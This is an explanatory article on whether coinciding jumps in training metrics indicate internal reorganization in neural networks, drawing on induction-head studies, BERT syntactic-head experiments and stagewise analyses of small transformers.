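# Simultaneous Jumps in Training Metrics as Evidence of Internal Reorganization in Neural Networks

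## What is measured during training and what a coincidence of jumps is meant to show

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over many thousands of small steps. Researchers track this process by computing metrics at intervals. Most of these metrics improve slowly. Occasionally one jumps, meaning it changes much faster than its trend before and after, and sometimes several jump in the same short stretch of training. Many researchers interpret such a coincidence as a sign of internal reorganization, in which the network changes which computation it performs rather than steadily improving the same one. They also use the timing of jumps to decide which internal mechanism produces which ability, so a mistaken interpretation can lead to other wrong conclusions.

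### The metrics

Most of the work concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A checkpoint (some papers say "snapshot") is a copy of the weights saved at one step of training. Researchers compute each metric for every checkpoint and plot the results in order of training step.

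The per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. At a probability of 0.05 the loss is 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and at 0.5 it is 0.7. People usually plot the average loss over a great many tokens, which can hide sudden changes in a few of them. If the loss on one token in every hundred drops suddenly from 3.0 to 0.7, the average falls by only 0.023. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden drops of this kind happen throughout training, at different times for different examples, and add up to a smooth curve.

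The in-context learning score uses the same losses to estimate how much earlier text improves the model's predictions. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compare the average loss at the 500th token of a passage with the average loss at the 50th. If those are 2.6 and 3.0 nats, the extra context lowers the average loss by 0.4 nats.

Attention heads carry information between positions in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. At each position, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far and copies information from the ones it attends to. An attention statistic reduces this pattern to a number. To compute the prefix-matching score, researchers feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measure how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. A score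 of 0.8 means that this token gets 80% of the attention on average. An induction head attends to this token and copies it. For example, once "Marie Curie" has appeared in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Curie" the next time "Marie" appears.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output, to recover some property of the input. A probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural might go from 55% accuracy at one checkpoint to 90% a few checkpoints later. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that activations can contain a property the network never uses. They also recommend training the same probe on random labels to measure how much of its accuracy comes from the probe alone.

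An output trajectory is the path that a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs trace during training. Olsson and colleagues take 10,000 tokens and record the model's loss on each one at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint's losses form a per-token loss vector, which is a point in 10,000-dimensional space, and the points for successive checkpoints form the path. A jump here can be a sharp turn, such as a change of direction after forty checkpoints of movement in one direction.

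### Why a jump in one metric is weak evidence

The best-known reason for caution comes from a dispute about model size, not training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. Some of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring rule often creates the suddenness.

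Suppose a test requires a ten-token answer and gives credit only when all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it earns credit with probability *p* to the tenth power.

| Per-token accuracy *p* | Exact match, *p*¹⁰ | Expected wrong tokens, 10(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 6% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
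| 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Each row adds 0.05 to *p*. The number of wrong tokens falls by 0.5 each time, while exact match rises by 3 points in the first step and 25 in the last. A small test set exaggerates the effect. On 50 questions, a model with a true exact-match rate of 3% gets every question wrong about a quarter of the time, so the curve may seem to start from zero.

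Schaeffer and colleagues concede that token errors are not independent, but they found the predicted pattern in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. Exact-match accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one has to change, add or delete to reach the right answer), the improvement was smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two scoring rules (exact string match and a right-or-wrong multiple-choice grade) accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. The same calculation applies to a single model during training, since *p* can rise with training steps instead of with size.

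The usual remedy is to use a continuous metric, such as the loss or the probability of the right answer. This only partly solves the problem, because a continuous metric can still rise steeply. The exact-match column above does so even though it is a continuous function of *p*, and so does the probability that a model gives to a whole ten-token answer. A curve is smooth when the metric is roughly proportional to whatever improved smoothly, and with an unfamiliar ability nobody knows beforehand what that is. How abrupt a change looks also depends on the time axis. A change between steps 1,000 and 3,000 of a 100,000-step run looks sudden on a linear axis but gradual on a logarithmic one.

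A metric may also change smoothly because it fails to capture what researchers want to measure. For example, a model that answers 9,412 when the correct answer is 4,412 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 5,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes token edit distance because it separates easy questions from hard ones poorly and does not correlate closely with exact match. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent abilities across BIG-Bench. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result would fall below their cut-off, even though the last increase is plainly a jump.

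Some sudden-looking changes also appear in continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two multiple-choice examinations, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The probability of the correct choice, which is continuous, also began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold. This is a bend in a curve plotted against loss rather than time, so it is less than a jump, but right-or-wrong scoring cannot have produced it.

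Even a jump in a continuous metric cannot show whether the network switched to a different computation. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it is an open question which changes in behaviour reflect genuine changes in internal mechanism.

### The argument from coincidence

Tracking several metrics is meant to help distinguish a change in the network from a quirk of scoring. A quirk that makes one metric jump should not make a differently constructed metric jump at the same step.

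Hong and Hong (2025) make this argument explicitly in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, and repeated the run with five seeds (the random numbers that fix a run's starting weights and often its data order). At each checkpoint they generated text and computed the average length of its correct words, the number of distinct correct and incorrect words, and two measures of how evenly the words were distributed. The loss curves stayed smooth, but these statistics changed together, most clearly at epochs 230 to 250. They take the agreement among "multiple independent, continuous metrics" as evidence that the change is a genuine reorganization rather than an artifact.

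Written out, the argument has five steps, and each needs something in order to hold.

1. The metrics are continuous. For this to help, a small change in the model's probabilities or activations must produce a small change in the metric, over the whole range that matters. Hong and Hong's statistics meet this condition less well than the word "continuous" suggests. They count a word as correct if it occurs in the training text and as incorrect otherwise, which is a yes-or-no rule. Their default way of generating text was greedy decoding, which always takes the top-ranked character, so a character that moves from a close second place to first changes the output completely.

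2. The metrics are independent. This cannot mean that they are uncorrelated, because a shared cause would correlate them. It has to mean that they would not move together if no reorganization took place. Arithmetical dependence, where two metrics move together because researchers compute them from the same numbers, breaks the condition, and Hong and Hong's two measures of evenness both come from the same word counts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives a related rule: a statistic offered as the mark of a transition is most convincing when it is not the metric being explained.

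3. The metrics jump in one window. Researchers need to fix the width of the window before they look, and they need checkpoints closer together than the gaps they want to rule out. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, two jumps 900 steps apart can look simultaneous. In Hong and Hong's runs the number of distinct incorrect words peaks near step 250, while the number of distinct correct words speeds up between steps 250 and 400. Whether that is one event or a sequence depends on the width chosen.

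4. No outside event explains the window. This takes a record of everything that changed from outside during the run, including the learning rate (the size of each training step), the data and the code that computes the metrics. Olsson and colleagues, for their induction-head study, checked the scheduled changes and found none that matched their window. A check of this kind covers only the events that somebody thought to record.

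5. So one internal change explains the jumps. This is an inference to the best explanation, and it does not follow by logic from the other four steps. It is as good as the list of rival explanations that the researchers considered, and chance belongs on that list. Somebody who tracks 20 metrics has 190 pairs in which to find a match, and a report of the two or three that lined up should say how many did not.

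### Three claims in one conclusion

Explaining simultaneous jumps by "one internal change" means claiming that the jumps share a cause, that the cause lies inside the network, and that the cause was abrupt. Any of these claims can be false even if the jumps are real.

Kangaslahti and colleagues group training examples whose losses drop at the same time, reasoning that such examples probably depend on the same newly learned concept. They note that two distinct concepts can appear at the same time, in which case the method wrongly merges their examples into one group. Timing alone cannot distinguish one change from two simultaneous ones, but researchers can test for a shared cause by delaying or blocking one of the changes. If the other metrics still jump on schedule, they had a different cause.

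A shared cause may also lie outside the network. A cut in the learning rate can lower the loss on many tokens within a few steps and shift the activations too, without the network forming any new computation. An error in the evaluation code can move several curves when the network has not changed. In mixed cases, new training data arrives and the network forms a new mechanism in response. The reorganization is then real, but the coincidence is poor evidence for it, because the new data might have made the metrics jump together anyway.

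People tend to assume that a change in training was abrupt without testing it, partly because of terms like "phase transition". *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a phase transition in physics is a change in large-scale behaviour that becomes sharp in an appropriate limit, which for a network means growing width, data or compute. A steep curve alone does not meet this definition. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe the training of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, as a phase transition. They track how two summary numbers for a document's internal representation change from layer to layer. Small differences in these numbers grow in one direction across the layers of untrained networks but shrink in every direction in trained ones. This is a difference in kind, but the test for it is the sign of a fitted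 number, which can pass through zero smoothly, so a change of sign does not establish that anything happened quickly.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) give direct evidence that an internal cause can be gradual. They trained small two-layer transformers to match an image to an earlier example and copy its label. The loss stayed flat while the model guessed between the two labels in view, then fell almost to zero as induction heads formed. By holding chosen activations fixed throughout training, they identified three subcircuits that each developed smoothly, and they suggest that the three interacted to produce the sudden fall. The arithmetic of the ten-token answer gives a rough idea of how this could work. If a task needs three parts at once and success is the product of their strengths, raising each strength from 0.3 to 0.9 raises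 success from about 3% to 73%.

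## Observation of language models: the induction-head transition

Much of the case for interpreting simultaneous jumps as reorganization comes from Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Four measurements of their language models changed during the same early period of training. They argued that induction heads, which form during that period, cause the other changes. They also proposed more broadly that induction heads produce most in-context learning (the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text) in transformers of any size. Later work has treated these two claims very differently.

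### How two heads copy a pattern

An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, which researchers write as [A][B]...[A]. In a novel, A might be "Mrs" and B "Dursley". The two heads form a circuit that predicts B in three steps.

1. At B's position, a previous-token head copies in information about the token just before it, so the position now carries a trace of A.
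2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with the traces at all earlier positions. The trace at B's position matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B towards the output, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

These steps work for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training data, so researchers test for induction heads with random tokens. A standard one-layer transformer cannot carry out these steps. A head's attention to a position depends only on what that position and the current one contain, and in the first layer each position contains only its own token, so the trace of A has to come from an earlier layer.

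Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked this description in two-layer models and reported the result in a comment published with the paper. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Attention to exactly the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple matching rule preserved about 65%, and a rule that also matched pairs of tokens added another 10%, so the three steps describe most but not all of what the induction head does.

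### Four changes in one window

The study covers 34 transformers, each trained once. Twelve are small models with one to six layers. Half of these have only attention heads, and half also have MLP layers, which process each position separately. Six are full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest are repeats of the small models trained on a dataset of books, two models with a changed architecture, and the unmodified controls for those two. Olsson and colleagues place the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens for the large models, or 1–2% of the way through training, and at 1 to 3 billion for the small models.

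During this window, the in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (as a geometric mean). The choice of positions mattered little. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving after the 50th token of a passage, but after the window it kept improving well beyond that point.

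The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly over the same stretch. The training loss also fell more steeply for a while than before or after, which the paper calls a bump even though the loss never rose. A change has to be widespread to show in the average loss. The fourth change was a sharp turn in the path of the per-token losses, visible in a two-dimensional projection by principal-component analysis. Three of these four signals come from token losses, so the four are not independent evidence.

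The one-layer models provide a natural control. They received the same data in the same order as the other small models, but they could not form induction heads, and they showed none of the four changes. If an odd batch of training data had caused the changes, it would probably have affected the one-layer models too. However, the control cannot show that induction heads in particular caused the changes, because a one-layer model also lacks every other mechanism that needs two layers of attention.

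Losses on individual tokens give more specific evidence. Olsson and colleagues compared them for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that the passage repeats. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first occurrence of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. General improvement would not explain the second change, but a mechanism that copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of a token would make this error. Olsson and colleagues present the passage as an illustration and leave the systematic comparison to the ablations described below.

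The score then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, which is harder to interpret. Its value was almost the same in the smallest multi-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so it cancels out when the score subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at the other (50 and 500). The score can therefore stay constant while a model learns a good deal, including changes in how it uses its context.

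### Moving the transition

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Every head computes a vector called a key for each position, and the current position attends most to the positions whose keys best match its own query vector. The "smeared key" models mix each key with the one before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position *j*, α is a number learned separately for each head, and σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, the key at B's position is almost entirely A's key. The head can then find B without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough.

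If induction heads were the main cause of the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the transition, and deeper ones might go through it earlier. If they were only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fit the first prediction. The one-layer smeared-key model developed in-context learning that its control never developed, and the two-layer model went through the transition sooner than its control.

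This tests how the behaviour formed, which removing a head from a finished model cannot do. Barez and colleagues point out that removal shows only that the head is necessary for a behaviour at that checkpoint, and that the behaviour may originally have developed for another reason.

Smearing the keys could also help other computations that use neighbouring tokens. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*. They mixed neighbouring keys in nearly the same way, and also mixed the values (the vectors that a head copies from the positions it attends to). On artificial sequences, a one-layer model with this change learned induction perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model. The change gave no advantage when the model had to memorize which token followed each of about 200 fixed pairs. The benefit was therefore at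 least somewhat specific to induction, though this memorization task is only one of many that smearing might have helped.

### Removing heads and the before-and-after vector

An ablation removes one component of a model so that researchers can measure what the model loses without it. Olsson and colleagues ablated single attention heads in small models more than 50,000 times. Each time, they ran the model normally and saved every head's attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads forced to keep their saved patterns. This measures the information a head passes on, but not its effect on where later heads attend. It therefore misses most of the contribution of previous-token heads, which help induction by directing a later head's attention.

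In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. If removing a head makes the model worse at using general knowledge, the context would have more to contribute, so the score would rise even though the model had become worse overall.

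The score is a single number, and many kinds of damage could lower it. A second analysis, in four steps, tests token by token whether removing a head reverses the particular changes from the transition.

1. Take the per-token loss vectors from the checkpoints where the transition starts and ends, and subtract the first from the second. The result is a list of 10,000 changes, one per token, negative where the model improved.
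2. Divide the list by its length as a vector, so that it has length 1 and records only a direction. This is the before-and-after vector.
3. At any checkpoint, remove one head and record how much the loss on each of the same tokens changes.
4. Multiply each of these changes by the corresponding entry of the before-and-after vector and add up the products. A negative total means that removing the head pushes the losses back towards where they were before the transition.

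An invented example with three tokens shows the calculation.

| Token | Loss before | Loss after | Change | Effect of removing head X | Effect of removing head Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| New name after a familiar title | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | −0.9 | +1.0 |
| Repeated phrase | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | +1.5 | 0.0 |

The changes have length 3, since 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, and dividing them by 3 gives the before-and-after vector (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3). The total for head X is −1.2 − 0.3 − 1.0 = −2.5, close to the −3 that a complete reversal would give. The total for head Y is 0. Removing head Y makes the model worse on average, but in a pattern unrelated to the transition.

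In the real models, the totals for induction heads were negative, so removing these heads partly undid the transition. This is better evidence than a fall in the score because it also counts tokens like "Potter", which the model should predict better without the head. But most losses fall during any early stretch of training, so most entries of the before-and-after vector are probably negative. An ablation that raises the loss on every token would then also get a negative total. Dividing the total by the size of the ablation's effect would help distinguish an ablation that closely reverses the transition from one that does heavy general damage.

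Olsson and colleagues list two unexplained exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head developed in the second half of training, and removing it also had an effect resembling a reversal of the transition. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head moved the in-context learning score in the wrong direction.

### The authors' grading and the composition-heads alternative

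Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

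The evidence is graded lower for models with MLPs because ablating a head can disturb an MLP layer that relied on its output, which makes the damage harder to interpret. The large models were not ablated. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model copy random sequences and also do more abstract work. One attends to the matching word when a sentence appears in several languages. Another attends to earlier lines that follow the same template as the current one, placing about 65% of its attention correctly. Such heads make a broad role for induction plausible, but a few examples cannot show how much of the total in-context learning they supply.

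The 34 models are also far from 34 independent coincidences, which weakens Olsson and colleagues' argument that two sharp transitions would hardly coincide by chance in so many models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that the timing of induction heads depends on the batch size (the number of passages in each training step) and the context length, but not significantly on model size. For models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a formula using only those two quantities predicted the number of training tokens seen before the heads form, with a correlation of 0.986. The models in the original study all had the same context length and mostly saw about a million tokens per step, so if one went through the transition at a given point, the others could be expected to do so at about the same point.

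The rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues take most seriously is that the model may be learning composition during the window, in which a head uses information written by a head in an earlier layer. Induction heads would then be only one of several mechanisms that composition makes possible, and they would appear together with the improvement in in-context learning without causing all of it. In a version that applies to large models, many kinds of composition heads form at once, and above some size the others together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do.

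Parts of the original study count against this explanation for small models. A one-layer model with smeared keys goes through the transition even though it has no earlier attention layer, so the jump does not require learning to compose heads across layers. The ablations in attention-only models also show that other heads account for little of the score. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a minimal transformer whose behaviour reduces to 19 quantities, three of which together make up an induction head. The head formed slightly sooner than usual when only those three could change during training, so it did not depend on anything else the network was learning.

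The version for large models could still be true, and there is some evidence that other heads form at about the right time. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several types of head through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, most induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared around the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the recipient's name when a sentence describes one person giving something to another, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of repeated tokens, developed on the same timescale.

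Within the limits of widely spaced checkpoints, these findings support the premise that several kinds of head form together. They do not support the conclusion that the other heads account for most of the jump, because Tigges and colleagues related the heads to performance on specific tasks and did not divide the in-context learning score among them. Doing so would require ablating each type of head, in large models, at checkpoints inside the window.

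### Later tests of the cause

Two groups have since controlled the formation of induction heads through the training data. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet varied the weight of repeated patterns in the training text of a 3-million-parameter model. More weight produced earlier and stronger induction heads, and suppressing the patterns prevented the circuit from forming.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model while excluding from its loss the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that excluded the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5%, so the drop depended on which tokens were excluded. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached prefix-matching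 scores above 80%, while only one head in the modified model did, rising gradually over 1,800 steps.

The sudden rises in the in-context learning score and in prefix matching both disappeared. This confirms that the two are linked, but it does not prove that the heads drive the score, because the intervention removed the reward for copying by any mechanism. Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only passages where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, and even the ordinary model showed no jump. The score had originally jumped because so much text repeats itself, and the jump mainly reflected the model learning to copy.

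This matters for the broader claim because "in-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model has to complete a new one. Some of these tasks need an answer that is not in the prompt, such as "Cairo" for Egypt after two other countries and their capitals. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks of this kind, and the modified model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the modified model did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at similar points in training. The main comparison used one training run of each model, but two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

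Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a compatible result by ablation. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt. Because some heads score highly on both measures, they removed the top heads of each type while sparing the top heads of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly.

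For the original score, the order was reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models tested, neither type mattered much more than random heads, which fits poorly with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small attention-only models.

Ablations of single heads also give limited evidence about the importance of induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head from small open models caused a significant loss of copying ability in three of them, but a weak or non-significant loss in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did as much harm or more. Other heads can take over when one is removed, so a weak effect does not show that induction heads are unimportant. In the small transformers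 that Singh and colleagues trained, accuracy was about 98% both when the strongest induction head was removed and when it was the only second-layer head left. Tests that remove one head at a time therefore tend to understate the role of induction heads as a group.

The transition may still prepare the way for abilities that induction heads do not themselves carry out. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found strong induction heads at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads only from around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still developed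 when they suppressed copying, so the usual abrupt transition is not a prerequisite. But their modified model kept one strong prefix-matching head, which leaves open whether a weaker and more gradual form of induction is enough.

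## Observation at finer resolution: whether the jumps still coincide

Whether two jumps count as simultaneous depends on how finely researchers measure. Olsson and colleagues saw their four changes within a window of about 2.5 billion training tokens in the large models, so one change could have started well before another. Later studies measured more parts of a model at more points in training, or split the loss into smaller pieces. They mostly found several changes in sequence where a coarser measurement would have suggested a single change.

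### Syntactic heads and grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained it with three seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In every run the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Over the same period, some attention heads began to attend to grammatically related words, and the model got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

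Chen and colleagues measured the attention heads against the grammatical links between words. In "She builds ugly nests", for example, "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "builds". To get a head's prediction of which word a given word depends on, they picked the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. For each type of link, such as adjective to noun, they kept the head with the most accurate predictions. The unlabeled attachment score is the share of words for which these chosen heads predict correctly.

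The measure of grammatical ability is BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing would yield 50% accuracy.

To date a jump in a metric *f*, they looked for the step *t* with the largest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

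where Δ is a fixed number of steps. The first bracket is the gain just after *t* and the second is the gain just before it. If a score goes from 20 to 21 to 35 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the value at the middle one is 14 − 1 = 13. This formula dates the start of a jump, but it returns a date for any curve, including a smooth one, so it cannot show that a jump occurred.

Chen and colleagues therefore replaced both accuracy scores with continuous versions (the attention given to the correct word, and the relative probability of the acceptable sentence). They also plotted the metrics against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. The jumps remained in both cases.

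The jumps started at different times. The attachment score rose first, as the loss began its steep fall. It levelled off while the loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy jumped during this second part of the fall. Chen and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the model's activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. The dimension fell for most of training but rose between the two jumps, which makes it less likely that the gap between them is just an error in dating.

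Even the BLiMP average combines tasks that behaved differently. Accuracy on most of them improved clearly at the second jump, but accuracy on some fell at the first jump.

### Suppressing the syntactic heads

To test whether the heads matter for grammar, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*₀ + λ Σ γ(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary loss, and the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ is the sum of two numbers, the largest attention weight that any head gives in one direction and the largest that any head gives in the other. A positive λ penalizes attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were as follows.

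| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty stayed on throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic heads are necessary for complex grammatical abilities. The table supports a weaker claim, because the penalized model still scored 17 points above guessing, compared with 24 for the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

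Chen and colleagues moved the first jump to different points in training by applying the penalty for different periods, and the jump in BLiMP accuracy consistently came after it, as expected if the grammatical ability depends on the heads. In models rewarded for syntactic attention, BLiMP accuracy jumped before the attachment score had levelled off, so the heads may only need to reach a certain strength for the ability to appear.

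But the penalty discourages every head from attending strongly to a linked word, whatever the head uses that word for. Linked words are often close together, so the penalty could also delay other computations that rely on nearby words. Chen and colleagues accept that a closely related factor may be responsible. They also compared 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, and found no correlation between the attachment score and either the loss or BLiMP accuracy. Forming syntactic heads may therefore matter during training even though the heads' final strength does not predict how well a model handles grammar.

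The loss curve of penalized models also bent at around step 6,000, well before the usual drop. Chen and colleagues argue that these models were learning to use more distant words. They hid one word in text fragments of various lengths and measured how well each model predicted it. Penalized models improved on the longest fragments first and then on progressively shorter ones, in a series of separate jumps, while their overall loss declined smoothly. Ordinary BERT improved on all lengths at once, though the wider gaps between checkpoints at that stage may have hidden a similar sequence.

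The two ways of learning seem to compete. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic heads formed sooner and more strongly than usual, although the benefit to the model was no longer significant after longer training. When they removed it after the change at around step 6,000, the attachment score never rose sharply. Removing it during that change produced the worst models.

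### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the induction-head transition in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps. They divided training into stages using a quantity that involves no attention statistic or test of ability, then looked for what had changed in each stage.

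This quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Suppose the weights are at a minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby settings whose loss is higher by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ

where *c* is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient (the full formula also has a logarithmic factor).

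For a model with two weights and a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region with loss below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only *w*₁², the second weight can change freely, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area 100-fold but the strip's area only 10-fold.

A free direction like this is an example of degeneracy, and more degeneracy means a lower coefficient. A weight that affects the loss through its fourth power contributes 1/4, between the 0 of a free direction and the 1/2 of a squared weight, because small changes to it affect the loss very little. Multiplying by a constant makes no difference, so 5*w*² contributes 1/2, just as *w*² does. Hoogland and colleagues also treat the coefficient as a measure of the model's complexity.

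Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights, so they estimate the coefficient at each checkpoint in three steps.

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights and take many small random steps, with a pull towards lower loss and another pull back towards the starting point.
2. Average the loss over all the settings visited. For the language model they used 20 random walks of 200 steps each.
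3. Subtract the loss at the starting point and multiply by a constant.

If many directions are free, wandering around barely raises the loss and the estimate is low.

Hoogland and colleagues then smooth the estimates, plot them against the logarithm of the training step, and place a stage boundary wherever the curve levels off. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic axis and the cut-off for what counts as level. The quantity being estimated is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training has usually not reached. They found that the estimates were stable anyway, and describe the reason as an open problem.

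The method gave five stages. The changes in the table come from the first version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of token positions; common three- and four-token sequences |
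| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

These boundaries are barely visible in the loss. On average, the loss falls more slowly in each stage than in the one before, from 2.6 nats per 1,000 steps in the first to 0.01 in the last. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five seeds they tried, and in three of those seeds the last stage split further.

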